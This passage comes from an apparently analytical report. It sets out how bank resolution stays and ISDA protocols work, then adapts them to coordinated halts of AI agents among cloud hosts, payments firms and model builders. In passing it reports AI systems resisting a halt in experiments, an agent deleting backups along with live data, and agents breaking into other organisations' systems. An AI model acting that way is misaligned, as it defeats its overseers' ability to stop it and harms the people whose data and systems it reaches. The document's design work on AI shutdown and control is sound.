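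The contract rule, which the Federal Reserve adopted in 2017, closes this gap. The OCC, which supervises national banks, adopted a matching rule. The current text bans most cross-default rights. It appears in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, as *Requirements for Qualified Financial Contracts of Global Systemically Important Banking Organizations* (2017). The rule covers derivatives and repurchase agreements (repos). In a repo, a firm borrows cash by selling securities and promising to buy them back.

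Under this rule, the dealer in the example would probably survive. The firms it owes couldn't end their contracts on the grounds that the mortgage lender had failed, and would have to wait for their regular payments. The firms that owe it money would have to keep paying, because the rule also treats the right to suspend payment as a default right. Both groups could still end their contracts if the dealer itself failed or missed a payment. A counterparty that claims a right to end its contract after a related company has failed must prove that right by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding legal standard.

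The rule treats guaranteed contracts differently because the counterparties have lost protection. If the parent had guaranteed the dealer's contracts and then failed, the counterparties would have to wait until 5 p.m. Eastern time on the next business day or until 48 hours after the proceeding began, whichever was later. They would wait until 9 a.m. on Wednesday if the proceeding began at 9 a.m. on Monday, and until 5 p.m. on Monday, 71 hours later, if it began at 6 p.m. on Friday. By then another company must have taken on the guarantee and the parent's shares in the dealer, with reasonable assurance that it will also get nearly all the parent's assets or the proceeds from selling them. Alternatively, the parent can remain responsible for the guarantee while it reorganises under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. If neither happens, the counterparties can terminate their contracts.

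But if the dealer itself files for ordinary bankruptcy, its counterparties can still terminate their contracts immediately, as Lehman's could. The rule mainly supports a "single point of entry" strategy, in which only the parent enters resolution. The parent's shareholders and creditors absorb the group's losses, and the subsidiaries, including the dealer, keep trading. This strategy would quickly fail if the parent's failure allowed counterparties to terminate their contracts with the subsidiaries.

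### Why the stay had to be written into contracts

A US law can suspend, or "stay", termination rights under a contract governed by US law. But large banks operate across borders (Lehman had subsidiaries in 21 countries), and one might have a contract with a Japanese insurer under English law. If the bank failed and the insurer asked an English court to confirm that it could terminate the contract, the court might not apply the US stay. The insurer could then terminate while the bank's US counterparties had to wait. If the insurer had agreed to respect the stay, it would find the stay much harder to challenge, because the court would be enforcing a contract the insurer had signed.

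ISDA says that in November 2013, authorities in Germany, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States asked it to change its standard documents to delay termination rights when a bank fails. Amending each contract separately would have been slow, since a bank with 5,000 counterparties would have had to negotiate 5,000 amendments. ISDA therefore used a protocol, which is a standard amendment that firms adopt by submitting a letter. Once two firms have adopted it, it applies to the contracts between them.

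The 2015 Universal Resolution Stay Protocol replaced a first version from 2014. Firms that sign it accept the stays that one another's national laws place on termination rights, whatever law governs the contract. They suspend the same rights for the same time as the failed bank's home law does, and keep the rights that law preserves. The protocol also limits cross-default rights when a related company enters ordinary US bankruptcy, although that part could take effect only after US regulations were in place. An annex extends the protocol to repos and securities lending. The ICMA, a trade association for capital markets, describes the aim as giving regulators time for an orderly resolution.

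Banks had reason to sign, but their customers were less willing. Asset managers, insurers and pension funds told the Federal Reserve that they wanted to choose which banks they signed with and leave out some foreign regimes. ISDA developed a separate protocol for these customers, with a module for each country. One module helps firms comply with Article 71a of the EU directive, which requires EU banks to include terms recognising the European stay in contracts governed by non-EU law.

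The 2018 US Resolution Stay Protocol more narrowly lets the largest banks and their counterparties amend existing agreements to comply with the US contract rule (ISDA 2018). According to the law firm Paul Weiss, it has two main parts. In the first, signatories accept the resolution regimes of the United States, France, Germany, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In the second, they give up cross-default rights, subject to conditions, where the law itself doesn't suspend them. A counterparty therefore again waits to terminate for as long as the relevant home law provides or, for a guaranteed contract after an ordinary bankruptcy, for as long as the contract rule's stay lasts.

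No law requires a pension fund to sign the protocol, but a global bank can't keep trading with the fund under contracts that break the rule. The fund must therefore sign, negotiate an equivalent amendment or trade elsewhere. The rule came into force in three stages between January 2019 and January 2020. It also covers older contracts if the bank signs a new one with the same counterparty.

### Arguments over the stay

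A stay starts only when the bank enters resolution or bankruptcy, so counterparties that expect this have a reason to leave first. Stock traders have the same incentive when they expect a market-wide halt. In the days before Lehman filed for bankruptcy, some dealers transferred their Lehman contracts to other dealers. Lehman lost the extra collateral that came with those contracts, which drained its cash before anyone had terminated a contract.

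A stay also doesn't oblige anyone to renew a short-term loan. One source of repo funding for Lehman's US brokerage shrank from $80 billion at the end of May 2008 to $650 million on 19 September, four days after its parent filed for bankruptcy. The US ban on cross-defaults doesn't restrict rights to end a contract at will, so a lender worried about a bank's parent can use such a right without giving a reason.

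ISDA argues that firms normally gain by waiting if a healthy bank is likely to take over their contracts, so a short stay and a quick transfer give them little reason to run. US rules also require the parents of the largest banks to have enough shares and long-term debt to absorb heavy losses, which should reassure the subsidiaries' counterparties. This helps only if the counterparties believe the plan will work, and they are least likely to believe it in a panic.

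Some of ISDA's members opposed any stay, even one of 24 hours. They argued that counterparties will wait voluntarily if a rescue is likely. Lehman's failure doesn't disprove this, since its derivatives counterparties had little prospect of a stronger firm taking its place. But a counterparty that would wait if everyone else did may still terminate if it expects a rush, and a stay removes the need to guess what the others will do.

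Another objection is that the stay makes counterparties bear part of the cost of a bank's failure. Suppose a fund uses a swap to protect itself against rising interest rates. During the stay, it doesn't know whether the swap will end up with a sound bank or an insolvent one. If it buys a replacement and the original is then transferred, it has two swaps but needs only one. If it waits and the original is left behind, it may have to buy a replacement at a worse price. Several of the roughly 30 responses to the Federal Reserve's proposal made the general complaint that counterparties that had not defaulted would pay for the resolution. The rule is also one-sided, because it restricts counterparties' rights against the largest banks but not those banks' rights against them.

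The Federal Reserve justified this by arguing that a global bank's failure threatens the whole financial system, and that counterparties may all be worse off if they leave together. The rights counterparties keep also limit what they can lose. If the swap moves $1 million in the fund's favour during the stay and their agreement requires collateral for such changes, the bank must post another $1 million. If it doesn't, the fund can leave once any notice and grace period have passed. The fund's main remaining risk is that prices move between the bank's last collateral payment and the day the fund leaves.

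The length of the stay is a compromise. In 2011 ISDA asked for no more than 24 hours, and two years later it accepted two business days but opposed any power to extend them. An uncertain end date might make netting too unreliable for banks to count it when calculating how much capital they need, which would make credit more expensive. But two days is very little time for an authority. Ten months after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, its estate had reconciled the lists of trades for only 45% of its contracts. A two-day stay is workable because the authority can transfer a counterparty's contracts together without first agreeing on what each trade is worth. It still has to know which contracts exist and who the counterparties are, so the bank must keep those records in order before it gets into trouble.

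A strict all-or-none rule for transferring contracts can also make it harder to split up a failed bank. According to ISDA, the FDIC has to transfer all of a counterparty's contracts, and those of its affiliates, to the same place. The authorities made such a split when the Dunfermline Building Society failed in Scotland in March 2009, selling part of the business, putting another part in a bridge bank and leaving the rest behind.

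Clearing houses are a harder case for stays. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and must pay the winner even if the loser has failed. If a stay prevented it from closing out a failed member's trades, its losses could grow and spread to the other members. But if it closes out the trades immediately, a bank in resolution loses trades that offset its other risks, just as the authority is trying to keep it running.

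The FSB keeps the bank's payments to the clearing house outside the stay. The clearing house can't end contracts merely because resolution has begun, but it can do so as soon as the bank misses a payment or a collateral call. The US contract rule goes further and exempts any contract to which a clearing house is a party. Lehman's failure gives some support for letting clearing houses act quickly. Clearing houses generally closed out the positions Lehman held for itself, and counterparties to its centrally cleared trades lost little, while many counterparties to its other trades lost heavily.

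### Whether authorities use their powers

ISDA wrote in 2013 that the US had for many years successfully run its resolution regime for banks with a 24-hour suspension of termination rights. This is evidence that counterparties and courts can tolerate a short stay in ordinary bank failures, but it doesn't show that a stay would restrain the counterparties of a global derivatives dealer. No bank of that kind has gone through resolution since the new stays came into force.

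The legal scholar Zhang (2026), in *Too Scared to Use*, doubts that authorities will use the wider resolution regime when they need it. He argues that resolution can't calm a panic about the whole system because it deals with one firm at a time. Even when only one firm is in trouble, he adds, officials can't be sure of that at the time, and they are reluctant to try an untested tool when a mistake could cause a recession. They turn to bailouts instead because bailouts have worked before.

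A year before Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss regulator had approved its emergency plans and called them ready to implement. The Financial Stability Board later found that the authorities could have carried out a single-point-of-entry resolution. Instead, they arranged a takeover by UBS, with $108 billion from the central bank and a government promise to cover about $10 billion of losses. Their concerns about resolution included the effect of imposing losses on bondholders and the practical risks of carrying out the plan.

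Zhang's American example, Silicon Valley Bank, is weaker. When it failed that same month, the FDIC took it over, set up a bridge bank and sold it under a purchase-and-assumption agreement, a kind of sale that the bank's own resolution plan had envisaged. This undercuts Zhang's claim that US regulators abandoned their plans. Regulators did go beyond the plan by protecting uninsured depositors and setting up an emergency lending programme for other banks. Those measures support Zhang's view that resolving one firm doesn't stop a wider panic.

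If Zhang is right, the stay has a serious weakness, because in resolution it can't begin until an authority decides to act. The US ban on cross-defaults is less exposed to this problem because it also applies when a parent company files for ordinary bankruptcy, which doesn't require a regulator to be willing to use its powers for the first time.

Authorities may also need practice in choosing when to close a bank. In 1974, German regulators closed Herstatt Bank during the German working day. The bank had received currency it had bought but, because of the time difference, had not yet paid for it. Banks in New York held back payments, and the disruption spread around the world. The FDIC normally takes over a failing bank on a Friday evening and reopens it on Monday morning, so it can work over a weekend, when few payments fall due. Zhang proposes extending the regime for the largest institutions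 to those just below them, so that regulators can gain experience with serious failures that are unlikely to bring down the financial system.

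## How an AI system's actions differ from contractual obligations

A temporary stay suspends a legal right, and the operators of an AI system have legal rights against one another. For example, the payments firm's contract may let it close the manufacturer's account if the agent's builder shuts down, much as Lehman's counterparties could end their swaps when the parent company failed. A stay could make the payments firm wait, but it would not stop the agent, which may be sending emails and spending money in the meantime. How useful a stay can be for AI depends on how such actions differ from debts.

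### Declaring a halt and carrying it out

Suppose the FDIC takes over a bank on a Friday evening. An hour later, a pension fund that hasn't heard the news sends the bank a notice ending its swaps with the bank. The notice has no legal effect. If the fund then stops paying, a court can order it to pay.

Suppose the manufacturer announces at 11:00 that it has paused its purchasing agent, but nobody revokes the payments key. At 11:01, the agent pays invoice 4417, and the money leaves the account despite the announcement.

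The analogy to a stay still holds, but this difference changes the stay's terms. The operators' promise not to cut each other off can take effect by declaration, because a court can hold the firms to it. The agent's own actions stop only when someone withdraws a permission or halts the software, so an agreement among AI operators has to cover both the promise and the means of stopping the agent.

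### What happens during the wait

During a bank's stay, the bank must keep paying, and a counterparty's main risk is that prices move before it can leave. An AI agent, by contrast, can do new harm for as long as it runs. Perez describes an agent that sells off an investment portfolio faster than the owner can read the confirmations. Suppose the portfolio has 200 holdings worth $50,000 each, and the agent sells one every second. If the owner takes 90 seconds to notice and stop it, the agent will have sold 90 holdings worth $4.5 million. If selling and buying back costs 1% in total, restoring the portfolio costs $45,000, plus any tax on the sales and any rise in prices.

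A two-day stay that prevented the broker from cutting off this agent would make no sense, since the agent would finish in under four minutes. The analogy therefore fails for an agent that is itself under suspicion, but it holds where the agent has already stopped acting. If the model provider has withdrawn the model and the builder has blocked all pending instructions, the payments firm loses little by keeping the manufacturer's account open for another two days.

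### Losses that money doesn't repair

A bank and a pension fund can net all their trades into a single debt. But if the purchasing agent places twenty good orders and also emails one supplier's confidential quote to a competitor, the orders don't offset the leak. A court might award the supplier damages, but the competitor would still know the price.

A creditor's right to compensation after a resolution depends on comparing two sums of money, so nobody could offer a similar right to patients whose medical records an AI agent might publish.

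*Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate software through its screens, sorts actions into three types. An agent can fully reverse some, such as ticking a box on a form it hasn't submitted. It can compensate for others, for example by sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification. The rest, such as deleting archives or completing a financial settlement, are irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it would cost too much. It argues that the tools involved determine how far a task can be rolled back, so people can work this out before the task starts.

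However, the tool an agent uses doesn't by itself determine whether an action can be reversed. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, classes all external email as irreversible, whereas *Task-State Governance* treats a mistaken notification as something a second message can correct. Both are reasonable, because whether an email can be reversed depends on what it contains. A cancellation will usually correct a mistaken order if it arrives before the supplier starts work, but a second email can't undo the leak of a price. An operator that classifies actions by tool should therefore classify email according to the least reversible message the agent could send.

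If the possible loss is capped, for example by a spending limit, the operators can still use a stay and agree in advance who will bear the loss. Without a cap, they can't compensate the party that has to wait, so the analogy with contractual obligations fails.

### Unknown operators, copies and resistance

The written confirmation of a swap names both parties, but an AI agent's operator may be unknown. A victim can still halt the agent on the victim's own systems, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. But the victim can't agree to a stay with an unknown operator, because a counterparty gives up its right to leave the contract in return for continued performance by someone it can identify.

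An agent can also be copied, whereas a swap transferred from one bank to another is still a single swap. Copying an agent to a second server creates a second agent, and revoking the first one's login may not stop the second. A stay on "the agent" therefore has to cover every copy and every credential that any of them holds.

A debtor may hide its assets, but the debt itself does nothing to avoid collection. Perez makes the same point about Volkswagen's rigged emissions tests, where managers and engineers did the cheating and the cars were their equipment. An AI system, however, may work against a halt, as some models have in experiments, so the terms of a stay must include controls that don't depend on the system's cooperation. Operators without such controls can't keep the system's actions on hold, and the other operators shouldn't have to wait.

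### One authority or none

When a large American bank fails, the FDIC can transfer its contracts and bind all its counterparties. Nobody had comparable authority in the campaign against the Conficker worm, malicious software that began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet domain registries and service providers had to cooperate voluntarily, according to Perez. One participant later said that the group couldn't force anyone to do anything, because people would have quit.

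A stay is still possible without an authority, though its terms would differ. Banks used contracts to extend stays across borders, and AI operators could likewise agree in advance who decides. The EU's AI Act already requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on technical access and assistance. Perez notes that the provision doesn't specify what they owe each other when the system must stop, but the same agreement could cover that. Such agreements aren't available when agents meet strangers' agents on the open internet, where Reid and colleagues assume there is no central authority.

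### Contracts that execute themselves

In some financial contracts, software carries out the obligations, so owing a payment and making it are partly the same thing. ISDA's *Legal Guidelines for Smart Derivatives Contracts* (2019) discusses derivatives in which code calculates and makes some of the payments. Under an ordinary derivative, a person has to approve each payment, so a party in a dispute can withhold it. Code pays on schedule even during a dispute, so ISDA suggests that either party should be able to pause the automated payments and restart them once the dispute is over. The parties would also need a general override, since nobody can write every possible settlement into code in advance. ISDA also raises the possibility of letting a party switch off the automation early if that party expects a default.

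The ISDA Master Agreement contains a kind of pause. If one party defaults, or does something that could become a default, the other may withhold its own payments. The debt remains, and if the first party fixes the problem, the withheld payment becomes due on its original terms, possibly with interest. This is hard to reproduce in code because the program has to detect when a default begins and ends, and it has to leave the decision to the other party, which might prefer to keep paying. For example, a city that would owe millions if its swap ended would not want software to end the swap automatically.

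*Implementing a financial derivative as smart contract* (Fries, Kohl-Landgraf and colleagues, 2019) takes the opposite approach, with a derivative that terminates itself. Suppose a bank and a fund enter a swap, and each puts $1 million into a locked account as a buffer and another $300,000 into a separate account as a termination fee. If the swap's value moves $400,000 in the fund's favour overnight, the program moves $400,000 from the bank's buffer to the fund, which returns the swap's value to zero. The bank then has a short period to refill its buffer. If it doesn't, the program ends the contract and pays the bank's $300,000 to the fund, without needing either party's approval. The program also ends the contract if the market moves by more than the buffer can cover.

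The fee discourages a party from emptying its account to escape a losing contract. The parties can adjust their buffers only immediately after a settlement, so neither can wait to see which way the market is moving. Fries and colleagues built two prototypes, one on a central system and one on a distributed ledger, a record that several parties keep jointly.

A stay would have little effect on such a contract, since nobody exercises a right to terminate. Existing stays don't protect a bank that misses a payment, but under an ordinary contract the fund could give the bank another day. This program can't make that exception, and a market crash could end thousands of similar contracts within minutes. Fries and colleagues acknowledge that the termination could be difficult to enforce in a bankruptcy, and that paying the fee to the surviving party might conflict with existing law. They suggest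 assigning the fee to a third party. They have no solution for false alarms, in which the program ends a contract because of corrupt market data.

After the contract ends, the fund still has to replace it. Ikeno et al. (2021) point out in *Auction Type Resolution on Smart Derivatives* that replacing many trades after a default takes time and can cost more than the collateral. The two sides may also disagree about the final sum, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Ikeno et al. look for a process that an algorithm can carry out using rules the parties set beforehand.

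Even so, a self-executing derivative is much easier to pause than a purchasing agent. Its parties know each other, its effects are payments, and its program can enter only the states its designers wrote into it. Like an agent, it keeps running until someone halts it, but this automation alone doesn't defeat the analogy with the stay. The bigger obstacle is that an agent can do things nobody listed in advance, including some whose harm money can't repair.

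### When an agent's action binds its operator

Some of an AI agent's actions create contractual obligations. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that start or respond to transactions without a person reviewing each one. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or read the terms. If a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent orders cartons and the supplier's system accepts, the manufacturer owes the price just as if a human employee had placed the order.

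In 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only in countries that enact it. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, the Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to carry out that action. For the purchasing agent, that person would normally be the manufacturer rather than the model provider or the cloud host.

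Under the model law, the other party also can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew this or should have known. Suppose the order for ten times the usual shrink film had gone out. A supplier that had filled the manufacturer's orders every month for years would probably have had to query it. The new supplier didn't know the usual quantity, so it could probably hold the manufacturer to the order. The company that lowered its agent's spending limit too late would probably be bound too, unless the seller had reason to know the limit.

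A pause doesn't cancel promises the agent has already made. The accepted carton order stands, and payment is due on the agreed date. An offer the agent emailed on Monday may stay open during the pause, so a supplier that accepts on Wednesday can still create a contract. The manufacturer can usually withdraw an offer before the supplier accepts it, but someone has to send the withdrawal.

A clause like the one in the ISDA Master Agreement wouldn't excuse the manufacturer either, because it lets the party that did not default withhold payment. If the manufacturer pauses its own agent and misses a payment as a result, the manufacturer is in default, and such a clause would let the carton supplier hold back the next delivery.

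Operators and suppliers could agree in their purchasing contracts to allow more time for payment when an AI system is paused. Under the ISDA agreement, a missed payment becomes a default only after notice and a grace period of one business day. In ISDA's example, a bank misses a payment on Monday and receives notice on Tuesday. Wednesday is a public holiday, so the grace period falls on Thursday and the default occurs on Friday. ISDA suggests that parties could extend such periods when the technology fails. A similar extension for a pause wouldn't cost much, since two days' interest on a $50,000 carton bill at 6% a year is about $16.

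### Delaying an action before it takes effect

Operators can delay some actions, just as payment of a debt can be delayed. Perez proposes that the law require a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect for specified actions. A bank would hold a transfer before settling it, a host would keep deleted data recoverable for a time, and a message would sit in a queue before going out.

*Cordon* (2026), a system for agents that use tools, holds back all of a task's outside effects and releases them only if the task passes a check against the user's current intent, the agent's current authority and the relevant policy. If the task fails, the software discards the task's local changes and nobody outside sees anything. A check like this would catch a purchase above a newly reduced spending limit, as long as the software had not yet sent the acceptance. After release, the operators can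 only audit the action or compensate for it.

The delay has to come before the action becomes binding. In the portfolio case, the broker would have to hold each order before it reached the exchange. Holding the money before settlement would be too late, because a completed sale is already a contract with the buyer. A ten-minute hold would let the owner see all 200 sales in the queue and cancel them. But if the market were crashing and the agent was right to sell, the delay could cost the owner more than mistaken sales would have. Perez would therefore limit compulsory delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.

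A delay also helps only if someone reviews the action before the delay ends. If the payments firm held the overnight payment for an hour but the manufacturer's staff needed up to 12 hours to respond, the payment would almost always go through before anyone saw it. Delays are even harder to use in a negotiation, because the agent needs each reply before it can write the next message. Holding all the emails until the end of the task would stop the negotiation from starting. Holding each email for an hour would add six hours to a negotiation in which the agent sends six emails.

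### Escrow

In escrow, a third party holds money and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a payment standard for AI agents based on escrow. If a customer hires an agent to make slides, the fee stays in escrow until an evaluator approves the slides. If the agent is paused before then, the fee remains in escrow.

Escrow isn't enough when the agent needs the money to do the work. In Hua and colleagues' example, an agent converts $10 to Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. The fee can stay in escrow until someone checks the result, but the $10 must be released before then. Their standard therefore adds an optional underwriter, which charges the customer a $0.20 premium, requires the agent's provider to put up $1 as collateral, and repays covered losses up to a limit. If someone cancels the job before the $10 is released, the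 provider gets its collateral back, and the customer gets the premium back if the agreement allows. Once the $10 is released, a customer who loses money can only make a claim.

The standard also specifies who may release the $10. If the customer uses an AI assistant, both the assistant and either the customer or the underwriter must approve. The assistant and the underwriter can therefore release the money without the customer approving that particular release, which is a weakness if the assistant has gone wrong.

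Escrow protects the customer only against failures that its conditions cover. If the manufacturer had put the price of the film in escrow until delivery, the new supplier could still have collected the money by delivering exactly what was ordered, which was ten times too much film. Underwriting can cover a wider range of mistakes, but Hua and colleagues deal only with financial losses and tested their standard only in a simulation. A flaw in a widely used model could also bring an underwriter thousands of claims at once.

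### Undoing an action

People can treat an action as provisional if they can undo it. They often can't work out how to undo it afterwards, because the action may destroy the information needed to reverse it. *CoAgent* therefore gives each tool a preparation step that saves this information, a step that carries out the action, and a script that restores the earlier state. For example, before deleting a database, the tool copies its structure and contents. This copy must be stored where the agent can't reach it, because an agent with access can delete it too, as the agent at PocketOS did when it deleted the backups along with the live data.

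*CoAgent* has no reversal script for external emails and payments. Instead, it blocks them until the agents earlier in its ordering have committed their work, so that later changes by those agents can't make the email or payment a mistake. This prevents agents from interfering with one another, but it doesn't stop a payment that was wrong to begin with.

Few systems offer a way to undo actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. It also warns that restoring an agent can cause new harm. If the software restarts from a copy saved before a payment, it may make the payment again. *Cordon* guards against this by attaching data to each outside effect so that software can recognise a repeat.

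Reversing an action may also leave other people with losses. If the supplier has already cut the film to size, cancelling the order doesn't restore the roll, and the supplier will want payment for it. Before a user rolls back a task, the screen described in *Task-State Governance* marks the effects that the software can't automatically compensate for, which at least avoids falsely reassuring the user.

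To plan a pause, reviewers need to know how long each action will remain reversible. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools, lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that those labels don't directly state how to reverse an action, who may do so, what it would cost or how long the option lasts. If the cloud host keeps deleted files for 24 hours and the review takes 48, the files will be gone before the reviewers decide whether they need them. When the pause begins, the operators should find the earliest deadline of this kind and, before it passes, either finish the review or have someone save the files separately.

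## Designing a temporary stay for AI triggers

A pause gives reviewers time only if the other operators don't react by stopping too. If the payments firm closes the manufacturer's account because the builder has paused the purchasing agent, the manufacturer can't pay its carton supplier even by hand. A temporary stay would keep the payments firm from closing the account until somebody had looked at the agent.

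A brief search turned up no published proposal for applying a stay to AI triggers, so the design here is new and adapts the terms of the bank stays. The closest idea is probably the circuit breaker that Tomašev and colleagues propose for groups of agents, which halts the agents and immediately sends the anomaly for analysis. A stay, however, temporarily prevents further stops. The law doesn't supply terms either. Perez found that none of the forty instruments he surveyed fully explains how operators should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when they may resume.

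### Secondary triggers

Unlike the $5,000 limit, which fires because of something the agent did, a secondary trigger fires because another operator has stopped, even if the firm using the trigger hasn't seen the agent do anything wrong. For example, the payments firm has the right to close the manufacturer's account if the agent's builder shuts down. A cloud host might also reserve the right to suspend any customer that has lost its model provider, and a supplier's ordering system might cancel open orders from any buyer whose purchasing software goes offline.

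Each of these triggers can be sensible by itself. The payments firm may rely on the builder's software to catch fraud, in which case the account is riskier while that software is off. Problems arise when one trigger sets off another. Suppose the builder pauses the agent at eleven on Tuesday because of a misread decimal point in the shrink-film order, and the payments firm closes the account twenty minutes later. A payment to the carton supplier fails, so the supplier's system holds back Wednesday's delivery. On Thursday the plant runs out of cartons and stops packing.

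Under its central rule, the stay suspends secondary triggers but never stops the first operator from halting a system that operator believes is dangerous. The builder can pause the agent immediately, without asking anyone. The payments firm then has to keep the account open for the manufacturer's staff, although it can still block the agent's own key. The stay protects the manufacturer's business while the agent is off, much as the US ban on cross-defaults protects a healthy company whose sister company has failed.

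A stay can't help with stops that involve no trigger. If the cloud host goes down, the builder's software goes down with it, regardless of what anyone has promised. Much of the Google Cloud outage in May was this kind of failure. GitHub's limit on retried requests was an automatic trigger, but suspending it might have overloaded GitHub as well. Operators need fallbacks and spare capacity for failures like these.

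### What the stay covers and what starts it

The stay should cover automatic software rules as well as contract clauses. A promise to wait won't stop a payments system from closing accounts when a partner's status changes to "suspended". The operators should therefore add their secondary triggers to the map and give each automatic one a setting that postpones it.

Drafters should also consider having the stay cover rights to end a service at will, which the US ban on cross-defaults does not cover. Many service contracts let either side end them on notice, so an AI stay with the same gap would be easy to get around. Giving up that right for a few hours would be a very small burden for a cloud host.

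Other rights should remain in force, as they do in a bank stay. The cloud host could still suspend the builder over an unpaid bill from March. Paul Weiss notes that the US rules also allow collateral to change when exposure changes. Similarly, the payments firm could ask the manufacturer for a larger deposit if the manufacturer's unpaid bills grew during the stay.

A stay in a bank resolution waits for an authority to act, but the AI stay could begin automatically when an operator notifies the others that it has halted its part, saying what it has halted and why. An operator that someone else has halted should be able to give notice too. In the May outage, for example, Railway would have had to tell the others itself.

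The stay's time limit should run from the halt rather than the notice, so that an operator that waits an hour before telling anyone loses an hour of protection.

The notice also needs a digital signature or other reliable proof of who sent it. Perez argues that stop commands need such proof, citing the agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed their display name. A forged notice of a stay could be as harmful as a forged stop command, because an attacker could use it to discourage operators from cutting off a compromised agent.

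### The conditions for keeping it

A failed bank keeps its protection only while it continues to pay. Similarly, operators who want a stay for an AI system must keep the suspect system from acting. Everyone who controls one of the system's logins should revoke or block that login and confirm this to the others, perhaps within 15 minutes. If any confirmation doesn't arrive in time, the stay ends for everybody.

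The operators also have to hold pending actions. For the purchasing agent, that means the film order, the overnight payment and any unsent emails. The manufacturer's staff can take over anything urgent, such as the quote for the pump seals. Held actions should remain on hold after the stay ends until someone releases or cancels them.

Finally, the builder has to share its logs of the incident so that the payments firm can judge whether it was wise to give up a right for a few hours. The firm doesn't need to see every supplier's confidential prices, so the builder could give it the payment records and show the rest of the logs only to the reviewers.

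These conditions make the stay unattractive to an operator that just wants its agent to carry on. They also give the other firms a clear test. If a payment goes through on the agent's key at 11:40, the payments firm can cut the builder off at 11:41 without deciding whether the original alarm was justified.

### Operators that see harm themselves

An operator that sees harm for itself may stop at any time, without waiting for the stay to expire. For example, the payments firm might find forty more payments to the same unknown supplier, or the mail service might notice the agent's login in use from another country.

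The US bank rule requires clear and convincing evidence, which would be far too high a standard for halting an AI agent, because a wrongly delayed halt could let the agent do irreparable damage. An AI operator should be able to halt an agent before explaining why, and should be liable only for acting in bad faith.

A shared fault is harder to classify. Suppose the builder announces that the model in its agent has been leaking confidential quotes, and another company runs a different agent on the same model. That company has seen no leak and learned of the problem only from the builder's halt. But its own agent may have the same fault, so the news is more than a secondary trigger. The company should be free to pause that agent if it can name the fault the two might share. The stay would still prevent it from cutting off the builder's unrelated services.

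The stay shouldn't restrict defensive measures either. A company that hears about an intrusion elsewhere must be able to block suspicious traffic to its own systems. A stay that prevented such blocking in July, when OpenAI's agents were breaking into other organisations' systems, could have helped the agents.

A stay has to exempt stops required by law or government order. The EU's AI Act, as Perez explains, requires deployers of a high-risk system to suspend its use if they have reason to consider that it presents certain risks, and a contract can't cancel that duty. After the Commerce Department's order in June, Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5. A stay couldn't have delayed the withdrawal, but it could have prevented firms from cutting off the builders and customers that had just lost their model.

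### What happens at expiry

If the reviewers find that the alarm was false, the secondary triggers it set off should lapse permanently. The payments firm can't then use last Tuesday's pause as a reason to close the account next week. If the reviewers find that the alarm was real, each operator can use its secondary triggers, preferably in an agreed order.

If they reach no decision in time, the stops should also be allowed to proceed, though this may seem harsh when the delay is nobody's fault. Letting the stay expire gives the builder a reason to hand over the logs quickly, because it could otherwise extend its own protection by delaying. Other operators are also more likely to sign an agreement that can't restrict them indefinitely.

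Reviewers' failure to settle an alarm before the stay expires is also evidence about whether the alarm is real. Suppose 10% of alarms are real, and reviewers settle 90% of false alarms in time but only half of the real ones. Out of 1,000 alarms, 50 real ones and 90 false ones remain undecided. The probability that an undecided alarm is real is therefore 50 in 140, or 36%, up from 10% at the start.

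When the stay expires, every postponed trigger could fire in the same minute. The operators can avoid this by giving 15 minutes' warning and releasing the triggers one at a time, starting with those that do the least harm. They should also avoid letting the stay expire at three in the morning, when software would carry out the stops before anyone could object. If the suspect system has lost all power to act, the stay can last until people are back at work; otherwise, the operators will have to wake someone up.

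### One protocol for all the operators

A stay loses much of its value if one important operator hasn't agreed to it. The six operators on the purchasing agent's map form 15 pairs, so negotiating a separate agreement for each pair would be difficult but feasible. Twenty operators would need 190 agreements. With a common protocol, each operator would sign once, as banks did with ISDA's protocols, so twenty signatures would be enough.

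Some of the mechanics would carry over directly. Paul Weiss explains that under ISDA's 2018 protocol an investment adviser can sign one letter for many funds, at a cost of $500. An AI protocol could similarly let a builder sign for customers that authorise it. It would also need a technical annex, because signing doesn't change anyone's software settings.

Coverage grows slowly at first, because both firms in a pair have to sign. If 15 of the 20 operators sign, the protocol covers only 105 of the 190 pairs, or 55%. The best firms to sign up first are those that the most others depend on, such as cloud hosts, model providers and payments firms.

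Regulators gave banks a strong reason to use ISDA's protocol, but no regulator requires AI operators to agree to a stay. A large cloud host or model provider could make a similar protocol part of its standard terms, though it might write those terms to suit itself. A shared marketplace is another natural place to start, since it falls under what Reid and colleagues call federated governance and its members have already accepted common rules.

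### How a stay shortens a cascade

Suppose each stop causes $m$ further stops on average. The first stop causes $m$, those cause $m^2$, and so on. As long as $m$ is below 1, the total, including the first stop, is

$$1+m+m^2+m^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-m}.$$

Suppose $m$ is 0.8, with 0.5 from secondary triggers and 0.3 from technical dependence. One stop then leads to five in total, counting the first. A stay that holds back every secondary trigger reduces $m$ to 0.3 and the total to about 1.4. If the triggers fire when the stay expires, the stay has only postponed the other stops.

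Cascade sizes vary widely around these averages. If the number of further stops each stop causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, about 45% of first stops cause no others when $m$ is 0.8. The total number of stops has a standard deviation of ten, twice the average, so a few cascades are very large. When $m$ is 0.3, 74% of first stops cause no others and the standard deviation is about 0.9. Most of the benefit of a stay therefore comes from preventing rare, large cascades.

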